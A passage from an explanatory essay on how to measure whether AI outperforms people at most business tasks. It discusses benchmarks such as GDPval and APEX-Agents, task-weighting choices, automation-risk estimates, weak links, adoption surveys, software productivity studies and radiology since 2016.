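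Longer tasks are not always harder for models. In GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours. But when the Center for AI Safety sorted the Remote Labor Index projects by how long they had taken people, the newer models did no worse on the long ones. It concluded that time horizons don't suit this kind of work. For example, a model that can finish hours of coding in minutes may still be unable to transcribe a piece of music that a trained musician could transcribe quickly.

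The pass rules also differ, though not enough to explain a gap this wide. Suppose one grader in three prefers the AI's work on every task. Averaging the verdicts, as GDPval appears to do, gives a score of 33%, while a majority vote gives zero. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index also knew which work was the AI's, and their training had covered common AI failures. This may have made them harsher or better at finding real faults.

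A firm deciding whether to use AI would learn more from the test that is closer to its own work, such as GDPval for a consultancy that mostly writes reports or the Remote Labor Index for an animation studio.

### APEX-Agents and other tests of office work

Even GDPval gives the AI a tidy set of files. An office worker usually has to find the right file among many others, some of them out of date. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to help train and test AI, tried to reproduce this in *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), a test of work in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Teams of professionals spent five to ten days on invented client projects, sending messages and producing documents as they would at work. This created 33 simulated workplaces with an average of 166 files each, along with email, a calendar, spreadsheets and other software.

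The professionals then wrote 480 tasks based on these workplaces. They estimated that the average task would take an experienced person a little under two hours. One task is to work out whether information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law, with files about another client and about American privacy laws mixed in.

Experts also wrote between one and ten criteria for each task, and an AI judge decides whether each answer meets them. An answer passes only if it meets them all. In a sample of 747 decisions, the judge agreed with human experts 98.5% of the time. Checking these criteria is much easier than judging a video, because they are mostly facts or figures.

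When the test launched in January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash had the best score, passing 24.0% of the time, although it met 39.5% of the criteria on the average task. GPT-5.2 passed 23.0% of the time. Given eight attempts at each task, it passed at least once on 40% of tasks but passed all eight times on only 11%. By February, according to Brand and Burnham, Opus 4.6 had raised the top score to 30%.

*Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) warns that its APEX-Agents results aren't directly comparable with the public leaderboard, which uses a later version of the software and lets models reason for as long as they can.

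The experts who wrote the tasks tested them on leading models and revised them to make them harder, so a score of 30% doesn't show that people still do 70% of this work better. Vidgen and colleagues also had other experts do 96 of the tasks from scratch. They reported how long the experts took but not how many met every criterion, and some would surely have missed at least one.

Strict rules like this are common in tests of office work. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) describes a set of 516 customer and staff support tasks in which the firm's records must match the answer key exactly when the AI finishes. An AI that makes the right decision but enters it in a nonstandard form fails. The form matters in practice because a refund that the payment software can't read doesn't reach the customer.

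The research group MIT FutureTech ran a much broader study. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) turned 6,648 O\*NET tasks into about 12,000 specific examples and had 41 language models answer them. Workers with relevant experience rated each answer from 1 to 9 on how a manager would see it. A 7 meant the manager could use the answer without edits, an 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better.

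| Standard | Share of answers that met it |
|---|---|
| Usable without edits | 60.0% |
| At least as good as the average worker's | 49.7% |
| Better than the average worker's | 27.0% |

The same ratings can therefore support a claim that AI does most of these tasks, that it matches people at about half, or that it outperforms them at about a quarter. Only the last claim fits the definition of AI supremacy, and even that relies on the raters' memory, because they compared the AI's answer with their idea of an average worker's output rather than with anyone's actual work.

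These figures combine models of different ages and sizes, so they understate what the best ones could do. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the share of usable answers from leading models rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The study doesn't include newer models. Mertens and colleagues project that if progress continues at the same pace, AI will produce better work than the average worker on 78% to 91% of these tasks by 2030, but they consider this scenario especially fast because growth in computing power may slow.

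Mertens and colleagues also made the list of tasks easier for AI by using GPT-4 to select O\*NET tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time, which is a kind of exposure rating. Even on these tasks, 40% of the answers weren't good enough to use without edits, so an exposure rating is a poor substitute for a test.

The study covered only the part of each job that a model can do in writing. On that part, models did best in installation, maintenance and repair, with 69% of answers usable, and worst in law, with 50%. But a model might draft a good maintenance schedule for a lift without being able to replace the cable.

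Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists newer models' results on 122 public tasks modelled on professional work in 55 branches of industry. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9% of the tasks, ahead of Opus 5.5 with 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra with 42.6%. The models ran in different harnesses, and the ranking compares them only with each other, not with people. The scores suggest that leading models still fail more than half of a hard set of professional tasks, though perhaps many professionals would too.

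### What the tests leave out

The designers are mostly open about what is missing, and they usually have practical reasons.

| Test | Main omissions | Designers' reasons |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Physical work, dealing with other people, private data, specialised company software | It is a first version; expert grading is expensive |
| Remote Labor Index | Physical work, teamwork, contact with clients, long-term roles, most writing and legal work | Projects must be self-contained and quick to judge; AI could already do much of the writing; legal files contain private information |
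| APEX-Agents | Web search, questions to colleagues, all but three professions | Without web search, other researchers can repeat the test |
| MIT FutureTech's study | Physical work, files and software, long exchanges with people, answers over 700 words | Everything must fit in one prompt; raters have limited time |

All four tests give the AI a fairly clear request. At work, finding out what someone wants can be the hardest part of a task. OpenAI tested the effect of less detailed requests by cutting those in GDPval to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. A new employee might struggle as well, but could ask. Under the APEX-Agents instructions, the AI can't ask for help or clarification.

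Professionals spend much of their time dealing with colleagues and clients. Before building APEX-Agents, Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, who said they spent only 47% of their time on the core activities of their jobs. Meetings took 14% and other communication about as much. They might spend less time on both if AI did the core work, since a firm wouldn't need a meeting to divide up a job that one system could finish. But a client who has just lost a lawsuit will probably still want to talk to the lawyer.

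Nobody in these tests has to take responsibility for the result. If a consultant's market forecast is wrong, she may have to explain it to the client and correct it, and she might lose the account. Knowing this affects how she checks her figures and whether she accepts the job. The AI's work ends when it submits the files, and a catastrophic mistake usually counts as one lost task, the same as a slightly weaker report.

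Work that lasts for months is the hardest to include in these tests. Mazeika and colleagues excluded jobs such as improving a website's position in search results, because an evaluator can't judge them right away. They also left out open-ended roles, in which a freelancer might work for the same client for a year. A fair test of such a role could take a year to run, and the AI system would probably be out of date by then.

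## Adding tasks up to "most"

Even if researchers could test AI fairly on every task in a business, they would still have to decide how much each task counts before they could combine the results and say whether AI is better at "most" of the work. Suppose a small building firm needs 100 hours of work a week, and AI outperforms the staff at three of its five tasks.

| Task | Hours a week | Hourly wage | Weekly wages | Does AI outperform the staff? |
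|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice entry | 10 | $20 | $200 | Yes |
| Customer email | 20 | $20 | $400 | Yes |
| Report drafting | 10 | $40 | $400 | Yes |
| Contract negotiation | 20 | $100 | $2,000 | No |
| Supervision on site | 40 | $50 | $2,000 | No |
| Total | 100 | | $5,000 | |

In this example, AI is ahead on 60% of the tasks, 40% of the hours and 20% of the wages. The formula for AI supremacy therefore gives an S(t) of 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2, depending on whether tasks are weighted equally, by hours or by wages, even though nobody disputes the test results. Whenever AI is ahead on at least one task and behind on at least one, the choice of weights can put S(t) above or below 0.5.

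Counting tasks equally is the least reliable method, because the answer depends on how someone divides the work. If the firm's list split contract negotiation into research, meetings, drafting and approval, AI would be ahead on three of eight tasks, or 38%. If the list combined invoice entry and customer email into "office administration", AI would be ahead on two of four, which is half and not "most". Neither change would affect the hours or wages.

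A manager who wants to know how much staff time AI could free can weight tasks by hours, and one who wants to know how much of the payroll it could replace can weight them by wages. Neither method measures how much harm a mistake would do. An hour of supervision costs $50 whether or not it prevents a fatal accident, so the firm's insurer might prefer a fourth set of weights, based on the cost of failure.

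Requiring a larger share doesn't remove the problem, even if the threshold is above 90%, as in the survey by Zhang and colleagues. If AI beat the building firm's staff at everything except invoice entry, it would be ahead on 80% of tasks, which account for 90% of hours and 96% of wages, so it would pass only if tasks were weighted by wages.

### The 47% and 9% estimates

Estimates of automation risk can depend heavily on the unit of analysis. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, put the figure at 9%. They started from Frey and Osborne's risk scores and used the same cut-off, but looked at the tasks of individual workers instead of treating everyone in an occupation alike.

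Frey and Osborne studied 702 occupations from O\*NET, the American database of jobs. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled by hand the 70 they were most confident about. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought state-of-the-art equipment, given enough data, could do all of its tasks, and a 0 otherwise. They then trained a statistical model on these labels to estimate every occupation's probability of computerisation from nine O\*NET ratings of abilities that are hard to automate, such as manual dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others.

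Frey and Osborne classed a probability above 0.7 as high risk. Occupations in that range employed 47% of American workers in 2010. Another 19% worked in medium-risk occupations and 33% in low-risk ones, where the probability was below 0.3.

To check the method, the researchers trained the program on half of the labels and had it predict the other half, over 100 random splits. It correctly ranked an occupation labelled 1 above one labelled 0 about 90% of the time. This shows that the researchers had labelled occupations consistently, but they could have been consistently wrong about what machines would be able to do.

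Arntz and colleagues objected that people with the same job title often do different work. They used an international survey of adult skills, known as PIAAC, that asks people what they do at work. The survey recorded only broad occupational groups, so each American worker matched several of Frey and Osborne's scores. The researchers dealt with this in steps:

1. They gave each worker's possible scores equal weight.
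2. They estimated how the scores related to workers' tasks and to other characteristics, such as education, income and the size of the firm.
3. They used this relationship to predict a score for each worker, and gave more weight to the possible scores that were close to the prediction.
4. They repeated the second and third steps until the weights stopped changing.

Only 9% of American workers had a predicted score of at least 70%. The average across 21 countries was also 9%, and national figures ranged from 6% in Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria.

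Bookkeeping clerks show why the figure fell so far. Frey and Osborne gave them a 98% chance of computerisation, but Arntz and colleagues found that only 24% could do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. For shop assistants, the corresponding figures were 92% and only 4%.

Arntz and colleagues were right that an occupational average hides these differences. But contact with customers doesn't make a job safe, since a shop can install self-service tills. Their method may also have lowered their estimate, because predictions from a fitted relationship usually vary less than the scores used to fit it, so fewer of them are very high or very low. A job whose score falls from 72% to 68% no longer counts as high-risk, even though the work is almost as easy to automate.

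The 9% is a share of jobs, not the share of tasks that machines can do. If every job in a country had a score of 60%, the share of jobs at high risk would be zero.

The choice of cut-off can matter as much as the choice of whether to analyze jobs or occupations. According to a summary published by the Center for Jobs, a later OECD study that also examined tasks within jobs found that 14% of jobs in 32 countries had at least a 70% chance of automation, and another 32% had a chance between 50% and 70%. With a cut-off of 50%, the study's headline figure would have been 46%, almost the same as Frey and Osborne's figure for the United States.

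The 47% and 9% figures both count each worker once, regardless of pay. Frey and Osborne found that higher-risk occupations tended to pay less, so high-risk jobs would probably account for less than 47% of all wages. Neither team tested a machine on the work, so the figures are closer to exposure ratings than to evidence that AI outperforms workers.

### Weak links

The work that AI can't do also limits how much a business gains from the work it can. Suppose AI does the building firm's invoices, emails and reports instantly and for nothing, and the staff who used to do them move to negotiation and supervision. A week's output now takes 60 hours of human work instead of 100, so output per hour rises by at most:

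100 / 60 ≈ 1.67 times

Better emails can't raise this limit, because every week's output still needs 20 hours of negotiation and 40 hours of supervision, which economists call weak links.

Even 1.67 is optimistic, because it is achievable only if a clerk who enters invoices can also negotiate contracts. Suppose the firm instead dismissed the clerks and hired more negotiators and supervisors at current wages. It would have $5,000 a week to spend, and producing its current weekly output would cost $4,000, so output would rise to only 1.25 times its current level.

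If AI takes over a share S of the hours, output per hour can rise to at most 1 / (1 − S) times its original level. Moving from 49% to 51% raises this limit from 1.96 to 2.04, while moving from 90% to 95% doubles it from 10 to 20. The halfway point therefore has no special economic importance for this firm.

The preliminary paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the same reasoning to the whole economy. In its model, a business can partly make up for a shortage of one task by doing more of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily it can do so. If σ is 0, the business needs its tasks in fixed proportions. If σ is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of one task is enough to make output unlimited.

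Suppose AI supplies unlimited amounts of some tasks, and s is the share of total spending that used to go to them. If the amount of all other work stays the same, output is multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which makes up about 2% of the American economy, and to all cognitive work, which they put at about a third.

| Elasticity σ | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
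|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

With their preferred value of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work raises output by a little under 20%.

These gains are small partly because the calculation assumes nobody moves to other work. In the building firm, the three tasks AI has taken over made up 20% of wages. If wages are the firm's only cost and σ is 0.3, the formula gives a gain of 10%. But if the firm spends the savings on more negotiation and supervision, it can buy 25% more of both, and the total gain is about 38% (1.25 × 1.10 = 1.375).

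Jones and Tonetti have some evidence that σ is low. Businesses use far more computing power than they did in 2000, but the share of income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. If extra computing could easily make up for a shortage of other inputs, businesses should have spent a growing share on it as it became cheaper. But the statistics date from 2024, so they don't include the latest AI investment.

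Their history of automation supports the same conclusion. They estimate that if businesses had kept using machines only for the tasks machines did in 1950, the private sector would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (output growth not explained by extra labour and capital) by 2023. Machines would have kept improving at those tasks, but people would still have done everything else. The estimate depends heavily on how fast automation spread, which the researchers measured by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines were doing in each decade. If the true pace was half as fast, the minimum gap between the annual improvement of machines and people falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, leaving little support for their argument.

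The argument also weakens if AI can eventually do every task. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, considers an economy in which machines can replace people in all cognitive and physical work. Labour is then no longer a bottleneck, because a business can always add another machine. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth would explode once the last weak links disappeared. They disagree with more optimistic forecasters about how long that would take:

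- If AI continues historical patterns, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would have been at today's growth rate.
- If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, income in the model becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that faster growth requires automating "the vast majority of the weak links". In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks this view of bottlenecks largely explains why economists expect less growth from AI than the people who build it do.

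In the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links no longer involve human labour. The writer expects robots to match a typical person at general work by around 2030, after which shortages of things like energy would limit growth, and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The fastest scenario from a version of Jones and Tonetti's paper has 13%.

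Bayesian Investor fairly points out that the paper's historical data end between 2017 and 2023 and could easily miss a recent change. But the case for 2030 rests partly on METR's time horizons, which come mostly from software tasks, and the writer simply claims that the pattern extends to physical work. A long time horizon on programming tasks is poor evidence that a robot could supervise a building site.

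A business can sometimes remove a weak link without automating it. If the building firm switched to prefabricated houses, it might need only 10 hours of supervision instead of 40. AI wouldn't have outperformed the supervisor, but the firm's maximum output per hour would rise from 1.67 to 3.33 times its original output per hour.

### Fixed and updated task lists

Once a firm hands a task to AI, its staff need to spend fewer hours on it, and new tasks may appear. A year after the change, the building firm's staff might spend 20 hours a week negotiating, 40 supervising and 10 checking AI's work, a task that wasn't on the original list. If the firm now lists only what its staff do, and AI outperforms them at none of it, S measured by hours falls from 0.4 to 0, even though AI hasn't become any worse.

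Suppose AI then learns to negotiate better than the staff. It is now ahead on 60% of the hours on the original list but only 29% of those on the new one (20 of 70). When the firm hands over negotiation too, AI's score on an updated list drops back to 0. AI might therefore never reach "most" on a list of the work people still do, however much it takes over.

The firm could keep AI's tasks on the updated list and count the hours that people would have needed for them. But emails now cost almost nothing, so the firm might send ten times as many. Those emails would have taken people 200 hours, so AI's share would be 220 hours out of 290, or 76%, even though its abilities hadn't changed. If the firm instead weighted tasks by what it spent on them, AI's share would be close to zero.

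Jones and Tonetti's data show a similar difference for American private business, with all kinds of machines taking the place of AI.

| | 1950 | 1975 | 2000 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated | 33% | 55% | 72% | 81% |
| Capital's share of income | 35% | 33% | 33% | 42% |

In their model, capital's share of income is also the share of spending on tasks that machines do. Machines were doing most of the tasks by 1975, but those tasks still didn't account for most of the spending in 2023, because improvements in machines had made them cheap. The first row relies on ChatGPT's judgements, so the exact figures are doubtful, but the gap between the two shares in 2023 is very wide.

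The first row also uses a fixed list. Jones and Tonetti told ChatGPT to include only tasks that people could in principle do and that were part of the work both in 1950 and today. This rules out newer tasks such as repairing a computer. They treat new technology as a different way of doing an old task, so tilling the soil stays on the list whether a farmer uses hand tools, an ox and plough, or a satellite-guided tractor. Broad descriptions like this don't go out of date, but they can hide new work, such as repairing the tractor's navigation system.

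New tasks can give people work that no earlier list of tasks included. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo included both automation and new tasks in their earlier task-based models. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes five kinds of technological change, including these two, and argues that only new tasks are unambiguously good for workers, because they create demand for new human expertise. Jones and Tonetti point out that new tasks don't necessarily raise output, since each could become another weak link.

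Arntz and colleagues cite earlier research that found computers mostly changed the tasks within occupations, not how many people worked in each one. A list of occupations from 2019 could therefore contain job titles that are still in use but describe work that few people still do.

| List | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Work as it stood in 2019 | How much of that year's work AI can now do better than people | It becomes less relevant as the work changes |
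| Work people do now | How much of the remaining human work AI could do better | Tasks that AI takes over leave the list, so the score can fall as AI improves |
| All work done now, by people or AI | How much of current production AI does better | Someone must decide how to weight work that people would never have been paid to do |

A fixed list of tasks is best for working out when AI passes the threshold, because AI's progress can't change the list. Frey and Osborne used one when they limited their estimate to the mix of jobs that existed in 2010. But AI could pass the threshold on an old list while people stayed just as busy with newer work, as they did after machines took over most of the tasks of 1950. Someone deciding which skills to teach next year would learn more from an updated list.

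### Publishing the curve instead of a date

Researchers could publish the whole curve of S(t) under several sets of weights instead of choosing a single set. Suppose the task list stays fixed and AI overtakes the building firm's staff at one task at a time, in the years below.

| Year | Task AI wins that year | S by number | S by hours | S by wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoice entry | 20% | 10% | 4% |
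| 2 | Customer email | 40% | 30% | 12% |
| 3 | Report drafting | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| 8 | Contract negotiation | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| 15 | Supervision on site | 100% | 100% | 100% |

AI passes the halfway mark in year 3 by number of tasks and in year 8 by hours or wages. If "most" required 75%, the dates would be year 8 by number of tasks and year 15 by hours or wages. Readers can work out these dates from the curves without repeating the tests.

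The curves also show what a single date would leave out. AI makes no progress between years 3 and 8, and then its share of wages triples when it learns one task. A forecaster who counted tasks and saw only the first three years would extrapolate the gain of 20 percentage points a year and predict 100% in year 5, ten years too early. From year 8, AI is ahead on more than half of the work by all three measures, so the claim of "most" doesn't depend on which one is used.

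Some tasks have no test results. Existing tests largely leave out physical work, so in year 3 the firm might not know whether AI could supervise a site. The figure by hours would then have to be a range, from 40% if AI fails at supervision to 80% if it succeeds. Researchers could show this range as a band around the curve. Filling the gap with a guess would make the result look much more certain than it is.

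Plotting several curves doesn't correct a faulty test, because they all use the same wins and losses. The curves don't show weak links either, so researchers would also have to list the tasks that AI still loses. Publishing more detail doesn't mean people will use it. Frey and Osborne plotted American employment across the full range of probabilities, and Arntz and colleagues plotted their distribution too, but the debate has mostly been about the headline figures of 47% and 9%.

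Publishing the curves is better than publishing one date, because anyone who needs a date can read it from the curves. A contract or a bet needs a date, so its parties have to agree on the list of tasks, the weights and the required share before they see the results. If the building firm had promised its AI supplier a bonus once AI outperformed people at "most" of the work, then in year 3 the supplier would want to count tasks and the firm would want to count wages.

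## Being able to do the work and being used for it

AI supremacy can mean that AI would do better than people if firms gave it the work, or that it already does the work better inside firms. The first could become true the day a company releases a new model. The second takes longer because firms have to hand over the work first.

The formula for AI supremacy measures only what AI could do. To measure what it does in practice, each task needs one more term:

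D(t) = Σᵢ wᵢ · bᵢ(t) · aᵢ(t)

Here aᵢ(t) is the share of task i that firms have handed over to AI, from 0 to 1. Suppose AI is better at tasks that make up 60% of working hours, and firms have handed over a quarter of that work. Then S(t) is 0.6, past the halfway mark, but D(t) is only 0.15. Firms would have to hand over more than five-sixths of the work AI does better before D(t) passed 0.5.

Counting how much firms use AI doesn't give D(t) either. Firms also use AI for work that people do better, because AI is cheaper or a manager has insisted on it.

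Suppose a program checks insurance claims more accurately than an insurer's staff in a test. The insurer still has to connect the program to its policy and payment databases, some of them decades old, and agree with the supplier on who pays if the program rejects a valid claim. A regulator may require a person to approve every refusal. Checking the program's decisions may cost more than the program saves. Even if the program processes claims faster, customers won't get their money any sooner until the insurer also reorganises the department that sends out payments.

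René Vidal, an engineering and radiology professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Eadicicco (2026), in *This job has become the ultimate case study*, that a medical AI tool can take around eight years to get through development, clinical testing and approval in the United States. At that pace, a tool started in 2026 would reach patients in about 2034.

### What adoption surveys measure

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of American businesses whether they use AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that the bureau asked about use "in producing goods or services" until October 2025. In November it changed the wording to cover any business function. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share of firms using AI was 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026.

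The two wordings of the question don't give comparable results. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that actual use at the end of June was in line with those plans. If the old and new figures are read as one series, AI use appears to have roughly doubled in half a year, but some of that increase came from the change in wording.

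The choice of unit also affects measures of AI use, as it does when adding up tasks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but these firms employed 32% of workers. *AI adoption by firm size* (Poleg, 2026), with figures up to 9 August 2026, shows that about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest use it. Surveys of individuals give higher numbers still. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of people said they used generative AI for work in November 2025.

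These figures don't measure how well AI performs. A florist who has a chatbot draft her emails counts as a user, and so does a bank that has automated its fraud checks. Low use isn't evidence of poor performance either, since a firm may not have tried the latest models.

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). It asked about scale and results as well as use, including the use of AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out several steps on their own. Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

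The share of respondents reporting any benefit to profits, measured as earnings before interest and taxes, stayed at 37%. Only about 6% credited AI with at least 5% of those earnings and called its value significant, unchanged from the year before. Yet 80% said AI had made them personally more productive.

These are opinions about profits, and McKinsey sells advice on how to increase them. Even accurate answers would be weak evidence of whether AI outperforms people, because a cheap program can raise profits without doing better work. A program that does better work may leave profits unchanged if competition forces the firm to pass the savings on to customers.

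The survey is more informative about how poorly companies predict AI's effects on their own workforce. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount over the next year. In 2026, only 14% said it had. Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered both surveys. The share expecting cuts in the next year has since risen to 39%.

Nearly three-quarters of McKinsey's "high performers", the companies that reported large gains from AI, had fundamentally redesigned how they work because of it, compared with a quarter of the rest. That fits the idea that the need to reorganise delays the benefits, but there were only 92 high performers, and well-run companies may be better at both reorganising and making money.

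### More code, slightly more software

Software is a good place to look for effects on output, because programmers took up AI early and their tools record most of what they do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target for engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged each month within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, which colleagues normally review before adding them.

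The company's records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The average developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. To separate AI's effect from other changes, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

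Developers gained only about 12% when they first adopted AI. Most of the increase came later, as they used it more. That later increase could reflect practice, but better models came out during the same months, and the researchers couldn't separate the two effects. The company also didn't assign AI to developers at random, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Estimates of the average gain from adoption ranged from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method.

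AI also raised output more in newer code repositories, by 44% in those created since 2022 compared with 12% in older ones, though the smaller figure was not statistically significant. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. Still, firms with a lot of old software should probably expect smaller gains.

The extra work then piled up in review. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company kept up largely by having people check less. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI program reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't undo changes more often, which is mildly reassuring, but a security flaw might not show up for years.

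By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. He and colleagues compared developers using AI with the same developers before they used it, and never tested AI against a programmer, so the 90% figure doesn't show that AI outperformed the company's programmers. They found that pull requests became larger and included proportionally more new features, so developers weren't just splitting up their work to meet the target. But nobody measured what the added code was worth to customers.

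Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied work at a stage closer to its delivery to customers, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year could have been using AI privately. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work unsupervised.

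| Measure of output | Multiple of previous level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers saved 180% more sets of changes but released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to weak links, since people still have to review the code and prepare the release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, close to the value Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy.

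Customers used even less of the extra output. The researchers tracked new apps in four online stores, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps generally rose from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any store. The added apps may be poor, or people may be slow to find them, and the data can't show which.

The 30% figure could understate the gain if each release now contains more improvements. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where AI may help most. Still, a company that reported only its lines of code could claim that AI had made its developers 17 times as productive.

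### Radiology since 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. According to tportal's *Ova profesija trebala je među prvima 'nestati' zbog AI-a. Dogodilo se suprotno*, his reason was that the technology would soon surpass them. He assumed that this advice about jobs followed from his claim about ability.

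AI has since done well on narrow tests of reading images. In 2020, for example, a Google system outperformed all six radiologists it was compared with at finding breast cancer in a set of mammograms. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 1,357 medical devices that use AI, and Eadicicco reports that 1,041 of them were for radiology. In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Wu (2026) describes systems that measure tumours, flag urgent scans and sometimes suggest a diagnosis. But approval doesn't show that a device reads scans better than a radiologist, and many of the devices do something else, such as sharpening the picture.

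Radiologists have stayed in demand. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment in radiology will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. The average radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In November 2026, *Addressing Radiology’s Workforce Crisis* (Siddiqui, 2026) still described a shortage of radiologists and a growing number of scans. Hinton has since conceded that his prediction was too broad.

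O'Donnell and Jones (2026) report in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technologists. This shortage doesn't show whether Hinton was right, because technologists operate the scanners and his advice was about the doctors who read the results.

Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Radiologists also examine patients, write reports and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Even if AI were better at reading scans, a hospital might have good reason to keep a person involved. Assodigitale's *L’IA non sostituisce i radiologi, ma ne trasforma profondamente il lavoro* (2026) reports a hypothetical example from Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University, in which AI finds 95% of the nodules in chest scans and radiologists find 90%. In scans with 1,000 nodules, AI would miss 50 and a radiologist would miss 100. But the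 radiologist may notice some of the 50 that AI missed. If she finds 30 of them, the two together miss only 20.

AI outperforms the radiologist in this example, so bᵢ is 1, but the hospital gets the best result by using both. Whether the improvement is worth her salary depends on how many extra nodules she finds, how serious they are and how often she wrongly overrules the program. Wu warns that doctors can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. If Wu is right, hospitals have to keep training people to read scans even after AI reads them better.

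The employment figures therefore count against Hinton's advice but not against his claim about ability. They also don't show that AI created the demand for radiologists, because an ageing population needs more scans with or without AI. Most businesses would probably face a shorter delay than radiology has. An advertising agency doesn't need a regulator's approval to replace its copywriters, and a bad slogan doesn't put lives at risk.

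### Whether any threshold matters

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor argue that no level of ability has special economic significance, because the effects of AI depend on how it spreads. In a July 2026 lecture, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, divided the process into four stages:

- researchers improve what AI models can do
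- companies turn the models into useful products
- early adopters learn how to work with them
- organisations, industries and laws adapt

A new model that outperformed people at most business tasks would complete only the first stage. Narayanan expects the last stage to take decades and says it has hardly begun, even in software.

Narayanan's main example is electricity. Steam-powered factories had one large engine that drove all the machines through belts and gears. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric one and left everything else alone, which didn't bring the gains they had hoped for. The gains came when they put power wherever they needed it, rearranged the factory around an assembly line, and changed how they hired and trained workers. That took 40 years. He thinks companies that expect AI to be a "drop-in replacement" for employees are repeating the owners' mistake.

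The software company's experience partly supports Narayanan. Its output barely moved when management announced the target, and rose as developers used AI more and the company changed its review process. But this took ten months rather than decades. Narayanan could reply that the company was unusually keen and had only reached the third stage. That is reasonable, but it makes his timetable hard to test unless he specifies what would count as the fourth. He also allows for an exception if AI begins to improve itself so quickly that past technologies are no longer a guide.

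In *The Economics of Intelligence*, published by Google DeepMind's institute in October, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that thresholds matter but most people focus on the wrong one. In a summary of the essay, Imas distinguishes competence (skill at individual jobs such as coding) from coordination (how well AI agents work together). AI has become far more competent, while the economy has barely changed. He thinks the visible transformation may come from better coordination, which most tests don't measure.

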